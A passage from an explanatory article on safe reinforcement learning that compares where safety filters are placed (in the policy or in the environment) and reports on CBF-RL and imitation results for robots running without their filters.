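| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, placing the filter in the environment worked better than placing it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small. Several runs with the filter in the policy did not converge. This agrees with the paper's argument that aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the policy.

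With remedies, the filter in the policy caught up with the filter in the environment with a penalty. In statistical tests, at least one of its two improved versions always performed as well or better. However, training with the filter in the policy took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

A2C gave identical results for both designs when the researchers added no remedy, as their theory predicts. On the pendulum, both had a return of −177.1, and adding the loss on corrections raised this to −7.1. The A2C table for the building task appears to contain a copying error, because its figures for the loss on corrections are identical to those for TD3. The −13.6 in the table above may therefore belong to either algorithm.

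The experiments also confirm that fewer interventions do not always come with a higher return. On the quadrotor with TD3, a penalty in the reward cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return from −49.4 to −42.8. On the pendulum, the strongest penalty eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the point robot task with A2C, a penalty with weight 1 raised the number of interventions from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2.

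Every design permits the same actions, so they all share the same filtered optimum, and the best return in each row is a lower bound on it, up to sampling error. The gap between the filtered optimum and the constrained optimum is unknown because the filters for three of the tasks use safe sets that may leave out safe states.

Researchers had studied how replacement affects learning before this comparison. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) surveyed and benchmarked methods with hard safety guarantees. Markgraf and colleagues, who include Krasowski, cite that work for the observation that aliasing can hurt performance when the filter is part of the environment. They go on to explain why this happens and compare the remedies.

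### Running the policy without its filter

Engineers may want to remove a filter because it needs more computing power than the robot carries, or a more accurate position estimate than the robot's sensors provide. But the safety guarantee covers the executed action, which the filter has checked. Cao and Borrelli point out that this guarantee does not extend to the unfiltered policy.

Without the filter, a single unsafe action can take the system into states that never occurred in training, where the policy's behaviour is largely arbitrary.

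Learning from safe examples doesn't solve the problem either. Cao and Borrelli trained neural networks to imitate an expert controller in a simulated car race and tested them without a filter:

| Controller | Lap time | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert without filter | 5.171 s | 31 of 120 |
| Expert with filter | 5.219 s | 0 of 120 |
| Network imitating the expert | 5.144 s | 55 of 360 |
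| Network imitating the filtered expert | 5.189 s | 24 of 360 |
| Network trained with alternating safety steps | 5.139 s | 7 of 720 |

The network that imitated the filtered expert was trained only on safe actions, but it still broke the limits in 6.7% of episodes. The alternating method reduced this to 1% and improved the lap time. The lap times count only laps completed before the first violation. Cao and Borrelli still describe a filter at run time as a sensible fallback.

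Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, claim that a policy can learn to satisfy the safety constraint during training, so that the robot can then operate safely without a filter. Their method combines a barrier filter with an additional reward term. The filter has a simple formula, so it adds little computation even when thousands of simulations run in parallel.

The reward term depends on the agent's proposal. If $v$ is the proposed velocity, $v_{\text{safe}}$ the filtered one, $h$ the barrier function and $q$ the robot's position, the term is

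$$100\Big[\min\big(\nabla h(q)^\top v + \alpha h(q),\, 0\big) + e^{-\|v - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/0.25} - 1\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. The term is zero for a safe proposal. In their navigation task, a proposal that needs a correction of 0.5 costs about 113, while driving straight towards the goal at full speed earns 20 per step. A full-throttle agent would therefore pay heavily for behaviour that costs it nothing behind an ordinary filter.

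In that task, a point robot has to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test environments in which it succeeded:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The agents that trained behind the filter differ by 0.2 percentage points with it on and by 54 points with it off. The agent that trained with only the filter did worse with the filter off than an agent that had trained without one, probably because it had never experienced a collision and nothing in its reward discouraged unsafe proposals.

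The reward term seems to account for most of the improvement. The agent trained with the reward term alone succeeded in 91.9% of tests, and adding the filter to training raised this by 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The filter still prevented collisions during training. It also helped more when the researchers added random errors to the robot's motion. The agent trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of tests without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

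Removing the filter from the best agent raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into a box, but it doesn't satisfy a constraint never to fail. The filter is also inexact because it applies a continuous-time condition to a simulation that moves in steps. The theorem in *CBF-RL* includes an error term that vanishes only as the steps become infinitely short.

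Yang and colleagues also ran their policies without a filter on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot changed its speed to avoid obstacles when an operator's command would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where it caught its foot and stumbled when running a policy trained without the method. These runs show that the training can transfer from simulation to a real machine. The paper gives no success rates for them, so we can't estimate how often the robot would fail.
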